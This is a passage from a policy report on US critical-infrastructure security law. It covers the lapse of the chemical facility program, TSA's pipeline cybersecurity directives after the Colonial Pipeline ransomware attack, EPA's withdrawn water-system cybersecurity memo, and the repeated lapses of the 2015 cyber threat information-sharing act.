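Further extensions kept the program going until July 2023, when the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two more years. Senate supporters asked for unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected, arguing that Congress had not checked whether the program duplicated other federal rules. The authority expired on July 28. CISA told about 3,300 high-risk facilities that the rules no longer bound them and asked them to keep up their security anyway, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. CISA canceled inspections and moved its roughly 100 inspectors to voluntary work, as Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported.

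Industry groups wanted the law back, including some that had resisted regulation 20 years earlier. Their members had already paid for the fences and the plans, and the program gave them something they couldn't buy elsewhere, which was access to the government's terrorist watchlist. CISA's case for renewal rested on two sets of figures:

- **Inspections.** It had been doing about 160 a month, and more than a third of them found security gaps, as HSToday reported. The agency estimated that hundreds of gaps had gone unnoticed in the months after the lapse.
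- **Vetting.** It had been checking about 9,000 new names a month. Dark Reading's *CISA to Congress* reported an estimate by a CISA official, Kelly Murray, that the agency would probably have caught someone with suspected terrorist ties during the first four months without checks.

Murray's estimate is plausible, but only narrowly. DHS has since said that the program vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist, or about one in 38,000. At 9,000 names a month, four months of checks would cover 36,000 names, so CISA could expect about one match. A match means only that the person was on the list and isn't evidence of a plot.

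Opponents could point to the lack of proof that the program prevented anything. GAO had urged DHS to measure how much the program reduced facilities' vulnerability. Attacks on American chemical plants were very rare before the program existed, so their absence afterward is weak evidence that it worked. The first Trump administration had proposed ending the program in its 2020 budget plans. Plants also follow workplace safety and environmental rules, but supporters answered that safety rules address accidents and do nothing to stop thieves or infiltrators.

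The overlap argument seems weaker to me, because no other federal program screened plant workers in general against the watchlist or inspected inland plants for resistance to attack. The complaint about measurement is fair. But opponents did not have to persuade the Senate of either, because the program was about to expire and one objection blocked the quick renewal.

### What replaced it

GAO's *Chemical Security*, published on September 8, 2026, is the fullest account of what followed the lapse. CISA has not formally assessed the lapse's effects and no longer keeps the old program's data in a form that auditors could use, so the report relies heavily on interviews with officials, three trade associations, the sector's coordinating council and six companies. GAO warned that the industry interviews don't represent every facility, but everyone it interviewed named the same loss as the most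 serious.

Companies lost the ability to have employees checked against the terrorist watchlist, which only the government can search. They can still run criminal background checks on new employees, but these don't show whether someone is a suspected terrorist. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to let companies submit names voluntarily. The old vetting system had cost about $500,000 a year. DHS refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems with collecting personal data, and asked GAO to treat the recommendation as already implemented because CISA offers other help with staff security. GAO declined, which seems reasonable because none of that help includes access to the watchlist.

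The replacement is ChemLock, a free program that CISA started as a pilot in 2021 and expanded after CFATS lapsed. It is open to any facility with dangerous chemicals, so it could in principle reach far more sites than CFATS did. Its services include on-site security assessments, written guidance, staff training and practice exercises. But CISA can't make a company take part or order it to fix a weakness, and it no longer has the information to identify high-risk sites.

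CISA also has far fewer people to run it. Its active chemical security staff fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later, leaving about three-quarters of the authorized jobs empty. Officials told GAO they had cut most of ChemLock's on-site assessments as a result, along with inspectors' support for individual plants. Companies said they no longer knew whom to call. One said its former CISA contact had brought together firefighters, police, social services and a railroad after an illegal campfire spread to the plant's fence.

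The administration's budget for fiscal year 2026 went further and proposed eliminating ChemLock. The blog Chemical Facility Security News (2026) quoted the passage, which gave the sunset of CFATS as a reason for cutting inspectors and other staff. ChemLock survived, and in August 2026 DHS still cited it as the way it supports chemical plants. But the voluntary program had depended on CFATS for its inspectors and much of its expertise, and it shrank once CFATS's binding requirements ended.

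### Record of dates

| | Chemical facility security |
|---|---|
| Voluntary program began | October 1989 (Responsible Care); 2002 (its security code) |
| Statute first covered it | October 4, 2006 (section 550, without naming Responsible Care) |
| First enforceable duty | June 8, 2007, with the first questionnaires due in January 2008 |
| Status in December 2026 | Lapsed since July 28, 2023; only voluntary help remains |

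## Pipeline and water system cybersecurity

When Congress created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) in November 2001, mainly to protect air travel, it made the agency responsible for security in every mode of transportation, including pipelines. TSA could therefore order pipeline companies to improve their security, a power that its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, lacked over chemical plants until 2006. TSA relied on voluntary pipeline guidelines until a ransomware attack in May 2021, then issued binding rules within three weeks.

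The EPA, which oversees drinking water, also relied mostly on voluntary cybersecurity measures. In 2023 it tried to add cybersecurity to inspections that were already mandatory, but a federal court blocked the change. Hackers have since disrupted water systems in several states, but no federal rule requires water utilities to meet a minimum cybersecurity standard.

### Pipeline guidelines and company reviews

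TSA published its Pipeline Security Guidelines in 2011. It revised them in March 2018 to include most of the cybersecurity framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had written for industry in general. TSA also offered two kinds of review, both of which companies could decline. Its staff went through a company's security policies at headquarters in a Corporate Security Review and inspected individual sites in a Critical Facility Security Review.

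GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) found that TSA was running its pipeline security program with few staff and outdated information. The pipeline security branch had 14 staff in 2012 and 2013 but one in 2014, and the number of reviews rose and fell from year to year. TSA chose which pipelines to review first using a tool from 2014 that relied on 2010 figures for how much each pipeline carried. It had also not tracked for five years whether companies acted on the recommendations from its corporate reviews.

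The guidelines told operators to identify their own critical facilities but did not clearly define "critical." Operators of at least 34 of the 100 highest-risk pipeline systems said they had none. Power companies had done much the same with their "critical assets" a decade earlier, under legally binding standards.

Pipeline companies argued that regulation was unnecessary because their voluntary programs worked. Nobody could verify this across the industry because TSA did not track which companies had adopted the guidelines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026).

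DHS accepted all ten of GAO's recommendations, and by December 2020 TSA had rewritten the definition of a critical facility. TSA took longer to address its staffing problem, finishing a workforce study in May 2021, the month of the Colonial attack. GAO later reported that the study found the agency needed 41 percent more pipeline security staff and lacked people with cybersecurity skills.

### The Colonial Pipeline attack

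Colonial Pipeline's 5,500 miles of pipe carry gasoline, diesel and jet fuel from the Gulf Coast to the Eastern Seaboard. On May 7, 2021, the company found its business computers infected with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. A criminal group called DarkSide had gotten in through an old remote-access account that needed only a password. Colonial had no sign that the attackers had reached the equipment that runs the pipeline, but it shut the whole line down as a precaution. The shutdown lasted about a week, and drivers emptied gas stations across the Southeast. Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

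Before the attack, TSA had offered Colonial a voluntary review of its computer security. The company postponed it because of the pandemic and a move to new offices, its chief executive told Congress. A review might not have found the old account, but the delay shows the limits of the program, which let companies put off reviews indefinitely without penalty.

TSA's first binding cybersecurity rule for pipelines, TSA's *Enhancing Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2021), took effect at 12:01 a.m. on May 28, 20 days after Colonial announced the shutdown. It gave operators three duties:

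- **Report.** Tell CISA about any cybersecurity incident within 12 hours of identifying it.
- **Appoint.** Name a cybersecurity coordinator whom the government could reach at any hour.
- **Compare.** Check current practices against TSA's guidelines, and send TSA and CISA a list of gaps and planned fixes within 30 days.

This directive required companies to report where they fell short of the guidelines, but did not yet require them to follow the guidelines. According to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Department of Homeland Security Unveils New Cybersecurity Measures for Critical Pipelines*, the directive applied only to the roughly 100 operators that TSA itself had classed as critical. A company could therefore no longer avoid the program by deciding that it owned nothing critical.

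### Why TSA could act in 20 days

TSA's standing authority came from the 2001 law that created it. Ordinarily, the agency would still have had to propose a regulation and take public comments. But the law makes an exception when the head of TSA decides that transportation security needs a rule immediately. The agency can then issue a regulation or directive "without providing notice or an opportunity for comment", according to the statutory text quoted in a later version of the directive. It also does not need the Homeland Security secretary's approval.

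The main check on an emergency directive is that it lapses after 90 days unless a board of senior officials from several departments ratifies it. The board ratified the May directive, and the Federal Register's *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021) cited the Colonial attack as TSA's reason for acting.

A 2007 law had also told TSA to issue pipeline security regulations if it judged them appropriate, but TSA issued none for 14 years. The Colonial attack changed that judgment, and TSA already had the power to act. By comparison, the first grid standards became enforceable almost four years after the 2003 blackout, because Congress had to pass a law first.

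Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, partly because of the Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack, but pipeline operators were already reporting cyber incidents to CISA by then.

### Prescriptive rules and the 2022 revision

The law blog Data Privacy and Security Insider reported that TSA issued a second directive on July 20, 2021. It required operators to take specific measures against ransomware by set deadlines, write a plan for recovering from an attack, and have the design of their networks reviewed. TSA treated the details as sensitive and did not publish most of them.

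Operators objected that TSA had written rules for office computers and applied them to industrial equipment. An office can update and restart its computers overnight, but a pipeline runs around the clock and some of its controllers are decades old, so an update may require testing by the manufacturer and a shutdown of the line. Forcing a password change on a control system could lock out someone who needs the system in an emergency. Companies also thought that one set of deadlines could not suit all of their different networks.

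These were fair complaints, and they were mostly the kind of thing that a public comment period brings out. The emergency power that let TSA move quickly had also removed the step in which engineers could have pointed out the problems. TSA made corrections a year later instead. In 2022 it extended the reporting deadline from 12 hours to 24, and that July it replaced most of the prescribed measures with four results that a company had to achieve:

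1. Separate the control network from the business network, so that the pipeline can keep running safely if hackers get into the office computers.
2. Control who can get into critical systems.
3. Monitor those systems and detect intrusions.
4. Fix known software flaws in order of risk.

Each company writes an implementation plan for achieving these results, and the plan becomes binding once TSA approves it. For example, a company may be unable to update a compressor controller without stopping the flow of gas. Under a fixed deadline, it would have to stop the flow or ask TSA for an exception. Under the 2022 version, it can propose to cut the controller off from other networks until the next scheduled maintenance. These plans resemble the site security plans of the old chemical program. They also avoid the weakness of self-attestation, because TSA reviews them and can inspect companies for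 compliance.

### The permanent rule

Security directives expire, usually after a year, so TSA has to keep reissuing them. Its proposed permanent replacement, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (November 2024), would cover about 293 operators: 115 pipelines, 73 freight railroads, 34 passenger railroads and transit agencies, and 71 bus companies. The bus companies would mostly have to report incidents, while the higher-risk operators in the other groups would need a full cybersecurity program with yearly evaluations. TSA put the cost at $2.14 billion over ten years.

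Comments closed on February 5, 2025. A month later the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee wrote to TSA to ask about its plans for the rule (Livesay, 2025, *House Homeland Security Chairman Green requests information from TSA*). As of June 2026 TSA had not finished it. The Congressional Research Service thought President Trump's orders to cut regulation could delay and narrow the rule. The directives probably also reduce the pressure to finish it, since they already bind the most important pipelines. PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* (2026) describes a January notice under which critical pipelines must still submit implementation plans for approval.

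The emergency rule took 20 days, but the ordinary one is still unfinished about four years after TSA first asked for public comment in 2022. Pipeline duties therefore still depend on TSA renewing them. A single senator cannot end them by objecting to a vote, as happened with the chemical program, but a TSA administrator who disliked them could let them expire.

### Water systems must assess risks but not fix them

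TSA dealt with about 100 pipeline operators, but the United States has about 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. Most are small, and local governments own many of them. In nearly every state, a state agency enforces federal drinking water law on EPA's behalf. A federal cybersecurity rule therefore has to work through state inspectors and reach towns that have very little money.

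In 2002, Congress required water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their vulnerabilities once, including those in their computers. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 made this a recurring duty for systems of the same size. Every five years, each system must assess its risks, including cyber risks, and prepare or update an emergency plan within six months of the assessment. The largest systems had to finish their first assessments under the 2018 act by March 31, 2020, and the smallest covered systems by June 30, 2021.

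A utility certifies to EPA that it has done the assessment but does not submit the assessment itself. The law also sets no minimum level of security, so a utility that finds anyone on the internet can reach its pumps can comply by recording the problem and certifying that the assessment is complete. Some utilities did not complete even these steps. EPA announced in 2024 that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 did not fully comply, and that some still used default passwords.

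### EPA's 2023 memorandum

States inspect public water systems, usually every three years, in a review called a sanitary survey. The inspector looks at the water source, treatment, pumps and management, and the state must make the utility fix any significant deficiency. On March 3, 2023, EPA told the states that these existing rules also required them to evaluate the cybersecurity of the equipment that runs the plant. EPA reasoned that an inspector who has to check whether a pump works safely also has to check the computer that controls it.

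EPA issued this requirement as an interpretive memorandum, so it did not have to propose a regulation or answer comments. If its interpretation of the rules had stood, cybersecurity checks would have become mandatory almost immediately, even for water systems too small to be covered by the 2018 act.

The water industry had objected before the memorandum came out. In a letter of January 25, 2023, national associations told EPA that the plan would be ineffective and would burden both utilities and states, according to NACWA's *EPA Withdraws Drinking Water Cybersecurity Memo* (2023), from an association of wastewater agencies. On April 17, Arkansas, Missouri and Iowa asked the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit to review the memorandum, as the law firm Mitchell Williams reported. Two associations, one of them the American Water Works Association (AWWA), joined the case on the states'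 side. AWWA and its allies made several arguments:

- Congress had already chosen a process for water cybersecurity in the 2018 act, and EPA was going around it.
- The memorandum created new duties, so EPA should have proposed it as a rule and taken comments.
- Utilities have to tell the public about some survey findings, which could show hackers where the weaknesses were.
- State inspectors did not have the expertise to judge computer security.

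The argument about public notice was probably the easiest to answer, since EPA could have told states to keep cyber findings confidential where their laws allowed. The argument about expertise was more serious. The procedural argument was the strongest in court, because in the memorandum EPA expected states to do something they had not been doing and that many did not believe the rules required.

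The court stayed the memorandum on July 12, 2023, suspending it while the case went on. EPA withdrew it on October 11, citing the litigation (Fox, 2023, *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*). The judges never ruled on whether EPA had read its regulations correctly. But courts usually grant a stay only when they think the challengers have a good chance of winning, so EPA had reason to expect to lose. It went back to offering training, advice and free assessments.

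### Attacks on water systems since 2023

About six weeks after the withdrawal, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The device was on the public internet, and staff switched to manual operation. Later attacks used similar weaknesses. In April 2026, the FBI and CISA warned in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* that Iranian-affiliated hackers were disrupting industrial controllers in several sectors.

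The largest wave began on July 26, 2026. Minnesota officials said a coordinated attack had hit more than 30 community water systems in the state over two days. On July 30, the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reported incidents in at least seven states, with effects including flooding and loss of water pressure. The hackers had reached controllers over the internet and changed the devices' addresses and passwords, locking utilities out of their equipment. By August 4, at least 12 states had been affected, according to ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026).

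These figures measure different things. Ampyx Cyber's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation*, by a consultant who has long worked on the electric grid's rules, warns against adding them together because an incident report does not always mean that a system was disrupted. It also notes that investigators' suspicion of Iran was only a working hypothesis at the time.

The harm was limited. In Braham, Minnesota, a city of fewer than 2,000 people, hackers shut down the controls for the treatment plant and well. Officials asked residents to save water until the system was restored hours later. Some utilities elsewhere issued boil-water notices as a precaution. In *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations*, Willson (2026) found no reports of major drinking water safety problems and quoted a former CISA official who said the hackers had exploited failures of basic controls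 known "for, honestly, decades".

Braham is too small for the 2018 act, so it did not have to assess its risks. The 2023 memorandum would have covered it, and most systems would have had a survey under the memorandum by mid-2026. Even an inspector with little training could have asked whether the plant's controller was on the open internet. It seems likely that such checks would have prevented some of these intrusions, though it is hard to say how many because the inspectors lacked expertise.

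No binding federal rule has followed. The July 30 announcement contained only recommendations. A nonprofit Water Watch Center opened in August to connect utilities with free help. By late November, more than 100 systems in 26 states had contacted it (Teale 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*), which is fewer than one system in a thousand.

Congress has two bills before it:

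| | Water Cyber Shield Act (S. 5368) | H.R. 2594 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standards | EPA, after consulting others | A certified organization made up largely of the water sector, subject to EPA approval |
| Model | An ordinary regulator | The electric grid's section 215 |
| Money | $300 million a year for cybersecurity, through existing water funds | None comparable |
| Progress by late August 2026 | Introduced that month, with one cosponsor | In committee since April 2025, with no hearing |

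AWWA supports the kind of organization in H.R. 2594, so the industry opposed the 2023 memorandum without opposing every binding rule. Like the utilities that backed mandatory grid standards, it wants to write the rules itself. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the committee responsible for drinking water, called the attacks "frightening" but told Willson that utilities needed more resources. A spokesperson for Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced S. 5368 with Senator Amy Klobuchar, said he might try to add it to a larger package before the end of the year.

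### Authority or severity

If legal authority decides the outcome, an agency that has it should be able to bind companies after an attack, and an agency without it should fail. If severity decides, the worse attack should produce the rule whatever the law says. The two sectors give four situations to compare:

| Situation | Power to set sector-wide rules | Events | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipelines before May 2021 | Yes | Intrusions into gas pipeline networks from 2011; activists shut five oil pipelines in 2016 | Voluntary |
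| Pipelines, May 2021 | Yes | Colonial shutdown | Binding in 20 days |
| Water, 2023 | Disputed | No large disruption | Stayed after four months, then withdrawn |
| Water, 2026 | Not without a new law or regulation | Attacks in at least 12 states | Advice, free help and two bills |

For almost 20 years, TSA had the authority to require pipeline security measures but kept its program voluntary, even as hackers got into pipeline networks and activists closed valves. It made the measures mandatory only after a fuel shortage. The severity of the shortage seems to explain when TSA acted, and the agency's existing authority explains how it could do so without Congress.

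The 2023 water case is the best evidence that authority matters. EPA was willing to bind utilities without waiting for a disaster, but its legal basis was weak enough for three states to stop it in court. The 2026 case is less clear. The attacks reached many more places than the Colonial Pipeline attack but did much less total damage, so those who think severity matters more can argue that the water sector has not yet had an attack as severe as Colonial. A serious poisoning or a week without water in a large city would be a fairer test of that argument, and Congress might then act quickly.

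EPA can also issue emergency orders under the Safe Drinking Water Act to protect people from an imminent danger to their water, including a threatened attack, if state and local authorities have not acted. This power is better suited to ordering a particular utility to act than to setting a standard for thousands of them. Still, it means that the agencies differ partly in their willingness to use the law.

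A third explanation is the structure of the sectors. TSA could write to about 100 large companies, most of which could afford to comply, whereas EPA would have to reach thousands of towns through state agencies, some of which were suing it. This probably explains much of why Congress has not given EPA clear authority, since lawmakers have been reluctant for almost two decades to impose costs on the smallest systems, so legal authority is not an entirely separate cause. TSA got its power over pipelines in an airport security law passed two months after September 11, when pipeline companies had little reason to fight it. Water utilities have had to fight over authority directly, and so far they have mostly won.

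### Record of dates

| | Pipeline cybersecurity | Water system cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary program began | 2011 (TSA guidelines) | 2014 (AWWA guidance) |
| Statute first covered it | November 2001 (all transportation security); 2007 (pipelines by name) | June 2002 (one-time assessments); October 2018 (recurring assessments) |
| First enforceable duty | May 28, 2021 | March 31, 2003, to assess risks; none to meet a minimum standard |
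| Status in December 2026 | Binding through renewed directives; the permanent rule was still a proposal in June 2026 | Assessment duty in force; EPA's 2023 memorandum stayed on July 12, 2023 and withdrawn on October 11, 2023 |

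## Sharing cyber threat information

A hacker who breaks into one company's network often tries the same method on others. If the first victim quickly shares a copy of the malicious software, or the internet address behind the attack, other companies can block the attack. From 1998 the federal government encouraged companies to exchange such warnings, and in 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act to remove their legal reasons for not sharing them.

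### The sector centers

In May 1998 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 63, which encouraged each critical industry to set up an information sharing and analysis center. Members would report attacks to the center, which would warn the others without naming the victim. Banks opened theirs in 1999. NERC runs the electricity industry's center, and the chemical industry's warning center followed the same model.

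Companies often took more from the centers than they gave, because the company that reported an attack ran a risk while others got most of the benefit. Their lawyers had several worries:

- **Lawsuits.** Threat data can include customers' emails or internet addresses, and privacy laws limit when a company can hand these over. A report might also help a plaintiff show that the company had been careless.
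- **Antitrust.** Competitors that regularly exchange information can look like a cartel.
- **Public records.** Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone can ask an agency for the documents it holds, including a company's account of its own weaknesses.
- **Regulators.** An agency might use a voluntary report to start an enforcement case.

Companies overestimated some of the legal risks of sharing threat information. In 2002 Congress exempted infrastructure information from the Freedom of Information Act if companies gave it voluntarily to the Department of Homeland Security. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing was unlikely to break antitrust law. But a policy statement doesn't stop a private plaintiff from suing, so a cautious lawyer could still reasonably advise a company not to share.

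### The privacy fight and the breaches

The first major attempt at a legal shield was the Cyber Intelligence Sharing and Protection Act. The House passed it in April 2012 by 248 to 168, and a revised version a year later by 288 to 127. Privacy groups objected that companies could send customers' data to the National Security Agency (NSA) without first removing personal details. The White House threatened to veto both versions, and the Senate never voted on either. After Edward Snowden's leaks revealed in June 2013 that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, it became much harder to pass a bill that might give the agency more data. A Senate committee approved a new bill in 2014, but it didn't reach the floor.

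Two breaches then increased the pressure on Congress to pass a sharing bill. In November 2014, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea wiped computers at Sony Pictures and published its internal emails. President Obama sent Congress a sharing proposal in January 2015. That June, the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps the government's personnel files, revealed a breach that turned out to affect more than 21 million people. Within days, Senate leaders tried to attach a sharing bill to the annual defense bill, but fell four votes short of the 60 they needed to end debate. The Senate passed the bill separately in October, by 74 to 21, and it became law that December.

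The breaches probably explain the bill's timing better than its content. The House had already passed two sharing bills in April, before the personnel breach became public. Critics doubted that sharing would have stopped that breach, since the agency had neglected basic security, and they asked why the government should receive more data when it couldn't protect what it had. The bill's supporters had meanwhile given ground on privacy by accepting limits on what companies could send, which agency would receive it and how officials could use it. The bill imposed no costs on companies, so the Chamber of Commerce and other business groups that had fought binding standards could support it.

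### How the act works

The act covers two kinds of information. In the U.S. Code (2017), a "cyber threat indicator" is information necessary to describe or identify a threat, such as a software flaw, a way of tricking users or signs that someone is probing a network. A "defensive measure" is an action or tool that detects, prevents or reduces a threat. The definition excludes measures that damage or break into someone else's computers without consent, so the act doesn't protect companies that hack back.

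A company that shares under the act gets these protections:

1. **Lawsuits.** A court must promptly dismiss a suit over the sharing, if the company followed the act. When the recipient is the federal government, the company generally has to use the DHS channel.
2. **Antitrust.** Companies can exchange indicators and help one another against attacks without breaking antitrust law. Price-fixing and similar conduct remain illegal.
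3. **Public records.** Agencies must withhold the information from anyone who requests it.
4. **Regulators.** Agencies can't use it to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, although it can inform new cybersecurity rules.

In return, the company must remove personal information that it knows is there and that has no direct connection to the threat, or use software that does so. The word "knows" was controversial because a company that didn't look very hard could still comply, and the Senate rejected an amendment from Senator Ron Wyden for a stricter test. Officials can use what they receive only for listed purposes, which include cybersecurity, preventing deaths, protecting children, and prosecuting identity theft and espionage. Privacy groups thought the list was too long. They did win a rule that the president may add a second agency to receive the data, but not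 the NSA or any other part of the Defense Department.

For example, an employee at a bank might open a fake invoice whose attachment contacts a server abroad. The server's address and the file's digital fingerprint are indicators, and the filter the bank writes to block the file is a defensive measure. The invoice also contains a real customer's account number, which other banks don't need, so the bank deletes it. The bank can then send the rest to DHS or to its competitors with full protection. If it only emails the FBI, the sharing is still lawful and the information is still exempt from FOIA, but the bank would usually lack protection from lawsuits.

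The bank could also do nothing, because the act creates no "duty to share" and no duty to act on a warning, according to the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024). Under a neighboring section, the act doesn't let an agency demand information or make a grant or contract depend on sharing it. Agencies therefore can't use the act to make sharing binding through contracts, as happened with other voluntary security measures. However, these clauses limit only what agencies can do under this act. Congress can impose a duty through another law, as it did in 2022 for reports of serious cyber incidents.

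### Use of the automated system

The act required DHS to build a way to receive indicators in real time. DHS's free system for this, Automated Indicator Sharing, began in 2016. A company signs an agreement and sets up a server, which exchanges indicators with a government server and can feed them directly into the company's security equipment. Most of the indicators come from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

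The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog (DHS OIG), has tracked how many organizations use the system. These figures come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025):

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | Not given |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
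| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The volume of sharing has mostly depended on the decisions of one or two large contributors. It fell sharply in 2022 because a federal partner that had supplied about 9 million indicators stopped sharing them. It recovered in 2024 because a cybersecurity platform joined that March and supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. The agency's totals for 2019 and 2020 may be unreliable, since auditors couldn't confirm them.

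Between 2020 and 2024 the number of federal participants in the threat-sharing system fell by 65 percent, as did the number of non-federal participants. Legal risk can't be the main reason, because federal agencies have much less to fear from lawsuits and antitrust claims than companies do, and the legal protections didn't change in those years. A more likely reason is that participants didn't find the system useful enough. DHS OIG's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing* (2022) reports that participants told auditors most indicators lacked the context they needed to act on them. It attributes this to the system's limited functions, too few staff and outside factors. In 2025 the auditors added that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency hadn't done enough to recruit new participants.

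The raw participant counts understate the system's reach, because a single participant can be a sector center or a security firm that passes indicators to many others. In 2025, ten of the 135 private participants the auditors had asked replied, and they called the system useful. The organizations that had quit by then presumably thought less of it. The system costs an average of $1 million a month, or about $114,000 a year for each direct participant.

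GAO was more positive in July 2025, concluding that the act had contributed to sharing and that nonfederal organizations had no readily available way to share before it. That seems too generous, since the sector centers had been passing on warnings for well over a decade. The privacy record is better than critics expected in 2012. The Congressional Research Service reports that recent inspector general reviews haven't found personal information shared in violation of the act. However, DHS OIG sampled only 17 unclassified items for each of 2023 and 2024, and could easily have missed a rare failure.

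### What codification achieved

CISA 2015 shows that a statute can secure a voluntary program for years without requiring anyone to participate. For a decade, companies that wanted to share threat information could count on legal protections, whichever party held the White House. The act also faced little opposition from industry because it benefited companies and required little of them.

Putting information sharing into law did not make it mandatory, and the same bargain did little to move the law toward a requirement. The law created no list of covered entities and no penalties for an agency to build on, and its supporters had promised that sharing would stay voluntary. When Congress wanted compulsory reports in 2022, it wrote a separate law instead of amending this one. The Congressional Research Service has since raised the option of requiring some companies to share, such as cybersecurity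 firms and cloud providers, which see attacks on many customers at once. None of the main proposals to renew the law includes such a requirement.

### Two lapses and a speech amendment

The act expired after ten years on September 30, 2025, during a fight over government funding. Congress restored it on November 12 as part of the deal to reopen the government, but only through January 30, 2026. It lapsed again for a few days until President Trump signed a spending law on February 3 that extended it to September 30, 2026 and covered the earlier gap retroactively, as *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains. The September stopgap then extended the act to December 11.

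The act still protects sharing that took place before a lapse, but not new sharing. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) listed the lost protections against lawsuits, antitrust claims, FOIA requests and regulatory use, and warned that sharing might decline. Congress later restored protection for the gap, but a company deciding whether to share in October 2025 couldn't count on that.

Sharing seems to have continued anyway. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he hadn't seen "too much change" without a long-term law, though he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting. His members already had agreements and habits of sharing, so they are the least likely to stop, and his impression may not hold for other companies. But it is consistent with the figures from the automated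 system, where participation fell while the legal protections stayed the same. Companies can keep exchanging threat data without the act if they accept the legal risk, whereas chemical plants had no substitute for the watchlist checks they lost in 2023.

Senator Rand Paul will lift his block on a long-term renewal only if it includes an amendment to stop federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects to the agency CISA's work on disinformation under President Biden, whose administration denied that it had limited free speech. Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on Paul's committee, accuses him of confusing the agency with the law. That confusion may be why two of the renewal bills would rename the law. Paul has a real grievance, but the 2015 act doesn't govern what officials ask social media companies to remove. It is useful to him mainly because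 it keeps expiring and Congress has to renew it.

| Proposal | Would extend the act to | Other changes | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters's first bill (April 2025, with Senator Mike Rounds) | September 2035 | None | Stuck in Paul's committee |
| Peters's second bill (fall 2025) | September 2035 | Retroactive protection; new name | No long-term renewal has advanced in the Senate |
| House bill by Andrew Garbarino | 2035 | Selected changes; new name | Unanimous committee approval in 2025; no floor vote by October 2026 |
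| House version of the 2027 defense bill | Ten more years | Part of a much larger bill | The Senate version has no such provision |

Starks reports that senior cyber officials in the Trump administration have asked for a plain extension. As of early December 2026, the act is still in force but expires in six days, and it has no long-term renewal. Changes in committee leadership in January might matter more than another stopgap.

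### Whether the definitions fit AI

The 35 business groups campaigning for a ten-year renewal argued in a November letter that AI has made it more urgent, because AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws at machine speed and defenders need to share warnings just as fast. This is a good reason to want faster sharing but a weaker argument for the act itself, since most participants have left the automated system, which was built for speed.

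The act doesn't mention AI, but much of it applies to the information that companies would need to share about AI. A flaw that an AI model finds is still a "security vulnerability", and the definition of an indicator ends with a broad category for any other attribute of a threat, unless another law forbids disclosing it.

Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires, but that they should be updated for cases such as distillation attacks, in which someone sends an AI model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. A distiller with a paid account may never break into anything, and the developer's clearest complaint may be that the customer broke the terms of service. The act's definition of a threat excludes conduct that only violates a consumer agreement. Business accounts may fall outside that exclusion, but two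 competing AI developers that wanted to compare suspicious accounts would have to rely on their lawyers' guess, and they would want more certainty than that about antitrust law.

The Congressional Research Service also lists industrial control equipment as a gap. That concern looks overstated, because the 2015 definition of an information system names industrial control systems, including the programmable controllers that hackers attacked at water plants. Daniel proposes renewing the act unchanged for a medium term and rewriting the definitions in the meantime. That would give companies some certainty without locking in the 2015 wording until 2035, but Congress would need Paul's consent or a way to pass the renewal without it.

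### Record of dates

| | Cyber threat information sharing |
|---|---|
| Voluntary program began | May 1998 (sector centers); 2016 (automated system) |
| Statute first covered it | November 2002 (FOIA exemption for infrastructure information); December 18, 2015 (CISA 2015) |
| First enforceable duty | None |
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary; legal protections in force until December 11, 2026, after lapses in October–November 2025 and early 2026 |

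## Mandatory reporting of cyber incidents

A shared threat indicator describes a method of attack, but it doesn't show how many companies the attack has hit, what damage it did or whether the victims paid a ransom. Most victims weren't required to give the government this information. In March 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which requires organizations in critical industries to report serious attacks to CISA. More than four and a half years later, the requirement still hasn't taken effect because CISA hasn't issued the rule that defines who must report and what they must report.

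### A partial view

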